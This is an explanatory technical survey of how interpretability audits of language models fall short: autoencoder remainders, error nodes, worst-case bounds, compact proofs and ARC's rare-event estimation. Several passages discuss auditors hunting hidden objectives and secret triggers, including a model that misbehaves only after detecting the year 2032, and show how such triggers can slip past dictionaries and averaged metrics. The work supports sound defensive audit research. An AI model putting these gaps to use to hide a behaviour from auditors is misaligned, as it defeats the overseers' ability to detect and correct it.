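Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. Training minimized the average over many tokens of

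loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction from the features, and the bars denote the length of a vector. The first term is therefore the squared length of the remainder. The second term penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength z, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Multiplying by the length of the feature's direction d prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

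The sparsity penalty leaves weak signals in the remainder. Suppose a signal of strength s lies along a direction of length 1 that no other feature overlaps. Representing it with strength z gives a loss of (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, so a signal of strength 10 would be represented with strength 7.5, and one of strength 2 would be left entirely in the remainder, however much the model's output depended on it.

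In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty on feature activations and kept only the k strongest features on each token. This stops the shrinking, but a signal is now left out if its feature is not among the k strongest on that token.

### Variance explained

The most common measure of the remainder is the fraction of variance unexplained:

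unexplained = average ‖x − x̂‖² / average ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, and variance explained is 1 minus this fraction. The Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active features per token. The largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained left an error of about 11.5% in their 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

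These figures are averages, so even a tiny error can hide a signal that decides the output. Suppose activations in the complaints network have an average squared length of 100 around their mean. On one token in 1,000, premium status adds a signal with a squared length of 1 along a direction that nothing else uses. Dropping that signal raises the average squared error by 0.001, which is 0.001% of the total. Yet an auditor or any later layer can still read the signal from the original activations, getting 1 along that direction when it is present and 0 when it isn't. A dictionary that explains 99% of the variance could be missing 1,000 such signals.

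Real models can make the average even less informative. Many have massive activations, which are huge values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often including the first. They can be nearly the same whatever the text, and they attract the attention heads to those tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that they cause 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models to lie along a single direction. Autoencoders reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, so they score well even if they reconstruct the rest badly. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, then

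unexplained share of the rest ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, w is 97%, so the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 33 times the reported figure. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

In the models that Delisle and Tan tested, the share left unexplained outside the dominant direction was between 12% and 33%. Their dictionaries were fairly small, with 64 active features per token, so larger ones would probably do better. But the problem also affects dictionaries that other researchers rely on. In Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma models, the share unexplained outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the reported share.

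Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. This reduced the error on the rest by 33.9% in Qwen but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested, so most of the gap remained.

### The same remainder with different parts

Even an accurate measure of the remainder doesn't determine what the parts are. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows this with a short piece of algebra. Let the columns of W be directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and let Q be any rotation. The reconstruction depends only on WWᵀ, and

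(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The original and rotated directions therefore reconstruct every input identically. But a 45-degree rotation can turn a signal carried by one part, (1, 0), into one shared equally by two, (0.71, 0.71). A label that was right for the original part may fit neither of the new ones.

Because the rotated version needs two active parts instead of one, sparsity should discourage such rotations, but it doesn't always succeed. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starting points, keeping the 64 strongest features per token. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. On average, 47 of the top 50 features in one run had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

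Delisle and Tan trace this to the dominant direction, which many different combinations of features can reconstruct equally well. Adding a penalty on feature strength penalizes some combinations more than others. The penalty raised the share of top features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. An auditor who looked only at the error would have seen almost no difference between dictionaries made with and without the penalty.

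### Added prediction loss

To test how much the remainder affects the model's predictions, researchers replace the original activation with its reconstruction, run the later layers on it, and measure how much the prediction loss rises. This loss, called cross-entropy, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) also reports the KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with and without the replacement. KL divergence can reveal a change even when the correct token's probability stays the same.

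A rise in loss is hard to judge alone, so many papers report the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_replaced) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_zero is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. Gao and colleagues point out that this damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, if the original loss is 2.00 and the loss with zeros is 12.00, a reconstruction that raises the loss to 2.18 recovers 98.2% of the difference.

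In 2024, the largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million features for one layer of GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss. They preferred a stricter measure, the pretraining compute that an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

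Both figures can be true because prediction loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, using a tenth of the compute would raise it by only 12%. The 10% figure therefore means that discarding the remainder at a single layer worsened prediction as much as cutting training compute by nine-tenths would, not that the features explain 10% of GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimated that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of features.

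Variance explained and prediction loss can rank dictionaries differently. *ReSAE* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the part of a layer's activations that a linear formula can predict and trains the dictionary on the rest. These dictionaries explained less variance than ordinary ones, but they harmed the model's text prediction less when they replaced several layers at once. An auditor who chose between the two kinds by variance explained would have picked the one that harmed prediction more.

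*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing whole MLPs with sparse substitutes such as transcoders also raises prediction loss significantly. The paper's alternative expands each MLP into tens of thousands of specialized sublayers, only a few of which are active at once. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, it lost less accuracy than the sparse substitutes at the same sparsity.

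Prediction loss is also an average, so it can miss a rare signal as easily as variance explained can. If losing the premium signal cuts the probability of the correct token from 50% to 18% on one token in 1,000, the average loss rises by only about 0.001. If the signal depends on a phrase that never occurs in the test text, the loss doesn't rise.

### Dark matter

Training a larger dictionary can reduce the error but may not eliminate it. When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error of increasingly large autoencoders, the fit was much better with a constant term, representing error that would remain at any dictionary size. They suggested that some of the activation might be unstructured noise.

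Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They looked for a table of weights B that predicts the remainder from the original activation:

r = Bx + e

Here e is the part that the linear prediction misses. B was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000. It typically predicted about half of the remainder, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. A linear formula predicted the remainder's squared length much better, accounting for 70% to 95% of its variation. Pure noise wouldn't be this predictable, so the autoencoders seem to consistently miss whole groups of directions.

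The predictable half is still unexplained, because B is a table of unlabelled numbers applied to the whole activation. Someone who knows B can estimate what the dictionary missed without knowing what any of it means.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features per token, the unexplained share of the variance followed the curve

0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

where W is the number of features. Applying the curve to several dictionary sizes gives these figures:

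| Features in the dictionary | Unexplained by the features | Still unexplained after adding Bx |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 31% | 12% |
| 131,000 | 25% | 12% |
| 1 million | 22% | 12% |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 19% | 12% |

Larger dictionaries absorb some of the linearly predictable part but leave e almost unchanged. In some other layers, e shrank slightly as the dictionaries grew. The last row is much less certain than the others because Engels and colleagues' largest dictionary had about a million features.

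The persistent part, e, affects the model's behaviour. When Engels and colleagues added e back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved by about as much as the size of e would suggest. They also trained new autoencoders on each part of the remainder. The one trained on e left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on Bx, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. A better procedure for choosing which features to activate reduced the total remainder by 3% to 5% but hardly changed e.

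Engels and colleagues conclude that e probably contains fewer undiscovered features than the predictable part does. The differences between the two new autoencoders are small, so they are fairly weak evidence about what e contains.

Small and large dictionaries reconstruct the same tokens poorly. An auditor can therefore use a small dictionary, which takes less compute to train, to find the passages that a larger one is likely to reconstruct poorly. If the safety claim concerns those passages, training a larger dictionary may not help much.

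### Concepts the model knows but the dictionary lacks

Templeton and colleagues measured the gap in terms of concepts. They checked whether the dictionary had a feature for things that Claude 3 Sonnet demonstrably knew:

1. Give the model a phrase that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and find the five most active features on the last token.
2. Have the model describe what each of these features responds to.
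3. Have a person judge whether any description singles out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept had a feature depended heavily on how often the concept appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reached slightly less than one in N, where N is the number of features that ever became active. In the largest dictionary, only about 12 million of the 34 million features ever became active. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion features that become active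 to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

This is a problem for an auditor looking for a hidden behaviour, because a secret trigger phrase could be rarer than the name of any London borough. Even if a hidden objective had a 60% chance of getting its own feature, and the auditor were certain to recognize that feature, the search would find the objective only 60% of the time.

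But a combination of features can capture a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The coverage test would still count New York City as missing.

Gao and colleagues ran a similar check with 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, looking for the single feature that best predicted the answer to each. They acknowledge that the check relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Both tests can cover only concepts that a researcher thought to include.

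### Error nodes

When analysts trace a computation through several layers, each layer adds its own remainder. Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph for each prompt. Its nodes represent the prompt's tokens, the active transcoder features, the most likely outputs and the remainders, and its arrows show how much each node directly contributes to another. The nodes for the remainders, called error nodes, have arrows going out but none coming in, so an analyst who traces an output back to one can't trace it any further.

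Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of direct input to important nodes that comes from tokens or features rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that the analyst can trace back to the prompt's tokens. The replacement score is lower because the untraceable share grows with each step. If every node gets 80% of its input from tokens or features and 20% from error nodes, only 51% of the influence is still traceable after three steps.

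One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. For the same prompt, an older design that gives each layer its own transcoder scored 0.78 and 0.37. An auditor who saw only the completeness scores would have thought the two designs almost equally good.

The graphs are also too large to read, so researchers remove the less influential nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Cutting it to 55 nodes, the default setting, lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

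For some prompts, the graph leaves almost everything unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a program that searches files for passwords, scrambling the letters to disguise the request. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. The transcoders had probably seen little text like this in training. Attackers use unusual text on purpose, so an average score understates how much this weakness matters in a safety audit.

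Even a graph without error nodes can leave out the main step, because these graphs take the attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the "B" in the list of options. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, from an AI Safety Camp project, uses sparse autoencoders to study how Gemma-2 2B chooses the right verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Removing the error nodes in the residual stream destroyed the circuit's performance, while removing those in the MLPs and attention layers did much less damage.

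Restoring a small group of features in later layers fully repaired the circuit, so the error nodes seem to matter because those later features depend on them. The team suspects that the errors contain half-finished features that the model builds up over several layers, but didn't manage to test this directly. Their attempts to read specific information from the errors with probes were inconclusive.

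The project also found that an average had overstated how well one circuit worked. The circuit, which had about 1,000 nodes, appeared to preserve 83% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Prompts on which the model had almost no preference distorted this figure, because for them the calculation divides by a number close to zero. On prompts where the model clearly preferred the correct verb, the average was 53%. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

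### Exact decompositions

Error nodes make an attribution graph match the model exactly on its prompt by adding the remainder to the graph. Any decomposition of activations can be made exact in the same way, by listing the remainder r beside its features. One image-analysis method that Kůr and colleagues discuss represents each concept as a group of directions and assigns the remaining directions to a residual. Parameter decomposition methods, which divide a network's weights instead of its activations, can also aim for parts that add up to the original weights.

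Exact reconstruction is guaranteed to preserve the model's outputs, and Kůr and colleagues extend this guarantee to approximate reconstructions with worst-case bounds. But the guarantee also covers useless decompositions. A dictionary whose only feature is anger is covered if a residual holds everything else. Gao and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, an infinitely large dictionary that reconstructs every activation with a single feature. It needs no residual, but it has no structure to interpret.

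Exact activations also don't guarantee that the parts' contributions add up to the output. Suppose the complaints network multiplies anger by urgency of wording, and both equal 1, so the output is 1. Adding either part alone to an empty input doesn't change the output, so the two contributions add up to 0. Removing either part from the full input changes the output by 1, so the contributions add up to 2. Kůr and colleagues show that adding and removing parts give the same contributions, with the correct total, when everything after the decomposition is a weighted sum plus a constant.

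If the reconstruction is only approximate, the contributions can add up exactly to the reconstructed score but not to the network's actual score. Suppose anger contributes 3 and a mention of a deadline contributes 1, while the network's actual score is 5. The two contributions account for the reconstructed score of 4 and leave 1 unexplained. Adding a residual of 1 makes the total exact but doesn't explain where that 1 came from.

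Kůr and colleagues also tested whether a better way of reading the concepts could recover the missing information. They used the image classifier ResNet-50 with 5 to 50 concepts. Training a new final stage to predict the classifier's outputs from the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the concepts themselves seem to lack most of that information.

For an audit, the residual's contribution to each output is more useful than the fact that the total is exact. Averaging can hide these contributions. Suppose half of all customers are premium, and the residual adds 1 to their urgency scores and subtracts 1 from everyone else's. Its average contribution is zero, but it raises premium customers' scores by 2 points relative to everyone else's. An auditor can catch this by comparing the residual's contributions for the two groups.

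## Bounding the effect of the unexplained remainder

An auditor doesn't have to explain the remainder if they can prove that it never changes the output enough to matter. Suppose the complaints network flags a message when its urgency score reaches a threshold. Let F stand for all the layers after the one that the analyst decomposed, so the network computes F(x) and the features alone give F(x̂). If the later layers never magnify a difference between two activations by more than a factor of L, then

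|F(x) − F(x̂)| ≤ L × ‖x − x̂‖ = L × r

where r is the length of the remainder. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If one layer can at most triple a difference and the next can at most double it, L for the pair is at most 6.

Suppose r is 5, L is 10, and the features alone give a score 2 points below the threshold. The remainder could move the score by up to 50 points, so the bound doesn't show whether the network flags the message. The remainder would have to be shorter than 0.2 for the bound to guarantee that the score stays below the threshold. The remainder's actual effect might still be tiny, because it reaches 50 points only if the remainder points in the direction that the later layers magnify most.

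When the bound is small enough, it can turn a partial explanation into an absence claim. To show that the network never flags a certain class of messages, the auditor would:

1. Show that the features alone keep the score at least m points below the threshold for every message in the class.
2. Show that the remainder is never longer than r on any of those messages.
3. Check that L × r is less than m.

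No message in the class can then reach the threshold, even though nobody has labelled the remainder. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether understanding 99% or 99.99% of a model is enough, because the bound measures how much effect the remainder can have instead of how much of the activation it holds. In the earlier example of the lost flag, the remainder had a length of 1, and the features alone left the relevant number 0.5 short of its threshold. With L equal to 1, the bound is 1, which is more than 0.5, so the auditor couldn't rule out the flag. A missing connection is the special case in which L is zero.

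The second step needs the largest remainder anywhere in the scope, and an average error can't supply it.

### Certifying the largest remainder

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated worst-case limits for sparse autoencoders and transcoders. They used a neural network verifier, a program that calculates with whole regions of activations instead of one activation at a time:

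1. Take a sentence and collect the activations that it produces when synonyms replace some of its words.
2. Enclose those activations in a continuous region.
3. Ask the verifier to prove that no coordinate of the remainder exceeds a limit δ anywhere in the region.
4. Search for the smallest δ that the verifier can prove.

They also searched the region for activations with large errors. The true worst-case error is at least as large as the largest one they found and no larger than the proven limit.

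In the first layer of GPT-2, the proven limit on a sparse autoencoder's error in each coordinate was typically below 1. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so a limit of 1 on each allows a remainder of length up to √768, or about 27.7. If L were 10, the output could move by up to 277. Later layers had larger limits, and the search also found larger errors there, so the limits weren't larger only because the verifier overestimated the error.

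Ladner and Althoff then retrained a layer-6 autoencoder to reduce its worst-case error across each region. This lowered the proven limit by about 90% and left about 14 active features on average, 81% fewer than before. However, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to stay among the top 20 when synonyms replaced words. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word.

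These limits cover regions around chosen sentences, one layer at a time. They extend through the whole model only if each layer's possible outputs fit inside the region the verifier checked for the next layer. At layer 6, the checked region was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff also verified dictionaries for single layers of Llama 3.2 1B, but haven't verified a whole language model.

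### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a model to prove how accurate the whole model is. Running the model on every possible input would also prove this, but real models have far too many possible inputs. The hope is that understanding the model makes a much shorter proof possible.

Their models were tiny transformers with one attention head, no MLPs and about 8,300 weights. Each received four numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could compare their proofs with the exact answer. They trained 151 models, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

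They first worked out how the models did the task. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest number usually dominates. The head then copies the number it attends to. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs of different lengths, which they measured by the number of calculations:

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
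|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared numbers | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that if one of these small transformers is right on certain simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from them. The third proof avoids checking even these simple sequences by using more of the explanation, such as the fact that the last number in the sequence barely affects which numbers get attention.

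The correction in the third proof shows how worst-case reasoning can make a bound looser than necessary. Suppose one part of a model contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. Minimizing each part separately gives 0 and −10, and so a lower bound of −10 on the total. But this uses y = 0 in one part and y = 10 in the other. Grouping the terms that depend on y before minimizing removes this error.

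The proofs assume that anything the explanation leaves out takes the values that would harm accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, in contrast to ordinary ablation, which uses zeros or averages. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, which is a major advantage over a feature label. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees were stronger for models that fitted the explanation better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to compare explanations by their accuracy and simplicity.

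The same method could bound how often a model does something harmful, if someone can define the harm mathematically. But claiming that the model never does it requires a 100% guarantee. Even the 95.3% guarantee would allow harmful behavior on up to 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

### Why small errors ruin a proof

The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was what they call structureless noise. The model calculates attention by multiplying several tables of weights. The explanation covers the one strong pattern in each table but not the small irregularities around it. When the researchers replaced each table with its strong pattern, the combined error was small in practice. But to prove a limit on the error, they had to assume that the irregularities combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude too high and gave no useful guarantee of accuracy.

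Ten thousand errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 1 if their signs are random, but to 100 if they all have the same sign. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows that the errors partly cancel. The researchers could show this only by multiplying out the tables, which the shorter proof was supposed to avoid. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why a network's small errors don't build up.

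More layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a rule for how the error limit ε grows from one layer to the next:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Kₗ is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference, and tₗ is the new error that the explanation adds at that layer. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.1, the upper limit on the total error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 102.3 after ten.

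### From toy tasks to language models

Later work has extended compact proofs to small networks that learn other mathematical tasks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a 2025 study of group operations (rules for combining elements, such as clock arithmetic), which found that a more detailed explanation gave a stronger guarantee for the same length of proof. But researchers still had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task.

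The 2026 paper proposes generating the proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct many layers at once. This is difficult because features interact. Suppose a neuron replaces negative inputs with zero and passes on positive inputs unchanged. If one feature adds 3 to its input and another subtracts 2, the neuron receives 1 and passes on 1. An analyst who considers the features separately gets 3 from the first and 0 from the second, for a total of 3 instead of 1.

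The proof approximates each neuron by its strongest feature and treats the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. A training penalty on the other features raised this share to 80% but also increased reconstruction error by about 20%. The trade-off was similar in a 124-million-parameter story model and in the Pythia family of language models.

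This produced informative bounds for individual MLP layers, but the bounds for the full model were too loose to guarantee anything useful about its behaviour. The increase from 8,300 weights to 33 million is therefore a smaller advance than the difference in size suggests.

### Estimating behaviour without running the model

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is pursuing this idea. It wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if the behaviour is too rare to appear in tests. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk on this research, gives the example of a model that misbehaves only once it detects that the year is 2032.

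ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ random tests, while estimating the three separate rates takes about 3 million.

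This is an estimate, not a proof, because it assumes that the three conditions are independent. If one hidden trigger made all three true together, the chance would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. From the three rates alone, we can prove only that the chance is at most 10⁻⁶. ARC accepts that such assumptions can fail, but expects every failure to have a structural cause that researchers could add to the calculation. An auditor who wants to rule out a deliberately hidden trigger should be especially wary of assuming independence.

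ARC's best-developed method starts from a mathematical description of a network's inputs and calculates how each layer changes the activations' averages, spread, correlations and more complicated deviations from a bell curve. For example, suppose a neuron replaces negative values with zero, and its input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A formula then gives the neuron's average output, 1/√(2π) or about 0.40, without any test inputs.

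Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested the method on MLPs with random weights. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the calculations. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and certain activation functions, this advantage grows in proportion to the network's width when the estimate must be sufficiently precise. The theorem concerns the average error over many random networks, so it doesn't limit the error for an auditor's particular network.

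The method did even better on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 test runs, its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. That many test runs would miss such an event about 99% of the time.

The advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. At the same width, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. ARC launched a public contest in 2026 to find better methods. In the first phase, which used 32 layers, the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, partly to make structural methods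 more competitive.

### What stops these estimates on large models

Random networks have learned nothing, so they contain no hidden objectives to find. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular complicated relationships between activations important, while its method tracks only the simplest ones. The researchers hope to give the estimator information about which relationships matter and to update it after each training step. In June 2026, an ARC researcher wrote that the team didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of this kind.

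Inspecting a finished model may not be enough to find that information. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone reading its code learns nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could hide an algorithm in the same way, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure form during training, so its method would not suit an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights.

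The calculations also need a mathematical description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues used random numbers drawn from a bell curve, but nobody has a comparably simple description of what people ask a chatbot. ARC proposes learning the pattern of real inputs from examples while still analysing the model through its structure.

In *Returning to ARC*, published in August 2026, the organisation's executive director notes that researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems but can't yet predict that rate from how the model works. *Returning to ARC* gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

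### AI and the proofs

AI already helps with parts of this research. Ladner and Althoff used generative AI to write the proofs behind their method in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Those proofs support the general method, but a verifier still has to calculate the limits for each network. Researchers at ARC use AI extensively and want to automate more of their technical work. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author of a contest entry that estimates activations through all 32 layers of random networks without sampling. The entry doesn't prove anything about a trained language model.

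AI theorem provers could greatly reduce the work of writing a separate proof for every model and task. They would help less if every proof that small errors cancel takes almost as much work as running the model on every input. They also can't prove that the score stays within the threshold if the remainder can push it past.

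## Testing whether an explanation follows the model's own computation

Even if an auditor could bound the remainder's effect on the output, the explanation might describe different steps from the ones the model uses to produce it. The functions 2x and x² agree at x = 0 and x = 2, so someone who tested only those inputs couldn't tell doubling from squaring. At x = 3, they give 6 and 9. Two programs can even agree on every input and still work differently, as merge sort and insertion sort do when sorting numbers.

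An auditor needs only the complaints network's outputs to show how often it flagged last month's calm messages. The auditor also needs evidence of mechanistic faithfulness to show that the network works out urgency from the message rather than recalling similar complaints from training, or that an explanation predicts the network's behaviour on unusual messages. This is because an explanation with the wrong steps can match the outputs on every test and still fail on the next input.

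### A memory that the model doesn't have

A transcoder replaces a computation in the model, and it can get the right answer by a method the model doesn't use. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, gives a small example of this. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation instead, so a poor set of features mostly makes that activation harder to read.

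The original network takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so for x = −3, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 3. Each number in the training data was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned the same two-neuron solution.

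Olah then made one input recur, a list p that begins with three 1s and has zeros everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that was active on p and produced p as its output:

extra output = p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

The transcoder's ordinary features for those three numbers also shifted so that they stayed inactive on p. The original network processes p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorized something that the network hadn't.

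This happens because the sparsity penalty favors using fewer active features. Handling p in the ordinary way takes three, while the memory takes only one. The memory's advantage grows with the strength of the penalty and with how often p recurs, and Olah found that the product of the two controls whether the memory forms. Language models also train on text full of repeated passages. A model may have memorized some of them, in which case a memory feature would be correct, but the feature alone doesn't show whether the model memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

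### Matching derivatives

Small changes to the input can expose the false memory. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the three numbers in p add up to 3, so the memory feature has strength 1 and outputs (1, 1, 1), the same as the original network's output. If the first number is raised to 1.1, the original network gives (1.1, 1, 1), but the memory feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

The Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes as each input changes. For the first three numbers at p, the two tables are:

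| | Original network | Memory feature |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder with an added penalty on the squared differences between the tables:

penalty = ‖J_network − J_transcoder‖²

Here the penalty is 6, although the reconstruction error on p is zero. A real layer has thousands of inputs and outputs, so computing the full tables would take a great deal of compute. Multiplying both tables by the same random vector and comparing the results takes much less, and gives the same penalty on average. In the toy network, this removed the memory feature, though the features for the three repeated numbers remained slightly wrong.

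A transcoder can also fake a derivative using a feature that is barely active. The feature ReLU(100x − 99.99) has a strength of only 0.01 at x = 1 but a slope of 100, so a sparsity penalty proportional to strength has little effect on it. Olah found that this trick was less of a problem with a penalty that penalizes weak and strong features more equally.

A perfect match is not necessarily the right target either. If a network stores concepts in superposition, one concept might be spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things. The Jacobian would then contain one strong pattern for the active concept and nine weak ones for the others. Copying the weak patterns would make the transcoder more complicated without explaining the current computation any better. Olah therefore wants a closer match but not an exact one, which leaves an auditor without a clear pass mark. The note calls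 its findings very preliminary, and it tests only a one-layer network whose method is already known.

### Several steps rewritten as one

When each layer has its own transcoder, each one must reproduce the activations after a single step, which limits how far its computation can differ from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues instead built their attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders, where each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.

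*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that such features can skip steps. The researchers built a two-layer network that decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d, where every input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them:

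i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, one neuron in each pair equals 1, so the total is 2 and i is 1. If only one pair differs, the total is 1 and i is 0.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but its eight active features were all in the first layer and acted as a lookup table. Four detected the four combinations for which the answer is yes, and the other four detected cases in which a pair matched. Separate transcoders for the two layers found the second step, which the cross-layer transcoder had missed.

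Outputs alone may never reveal a shortcut like this. A hand-written version of the table uses four terms, beginning with

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

The other three terms reverse the sign of a − b, of c − d, or of both. The four terms add up to i for every input between −1 and 1, including fractions. The derivatives with respect to the inputs also match, so even Olah's remedy would not detect the shortcut if it compared only the whole network's inputs and outputs.

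Intervening between the layers distinguishes the original network from the one-step sum. If a researcher sets e, f, g and h to zero when the answer is yes, i falls from 1 to 0 in the original network. The one-step sum stays at 1 because it doesn't use those four values.

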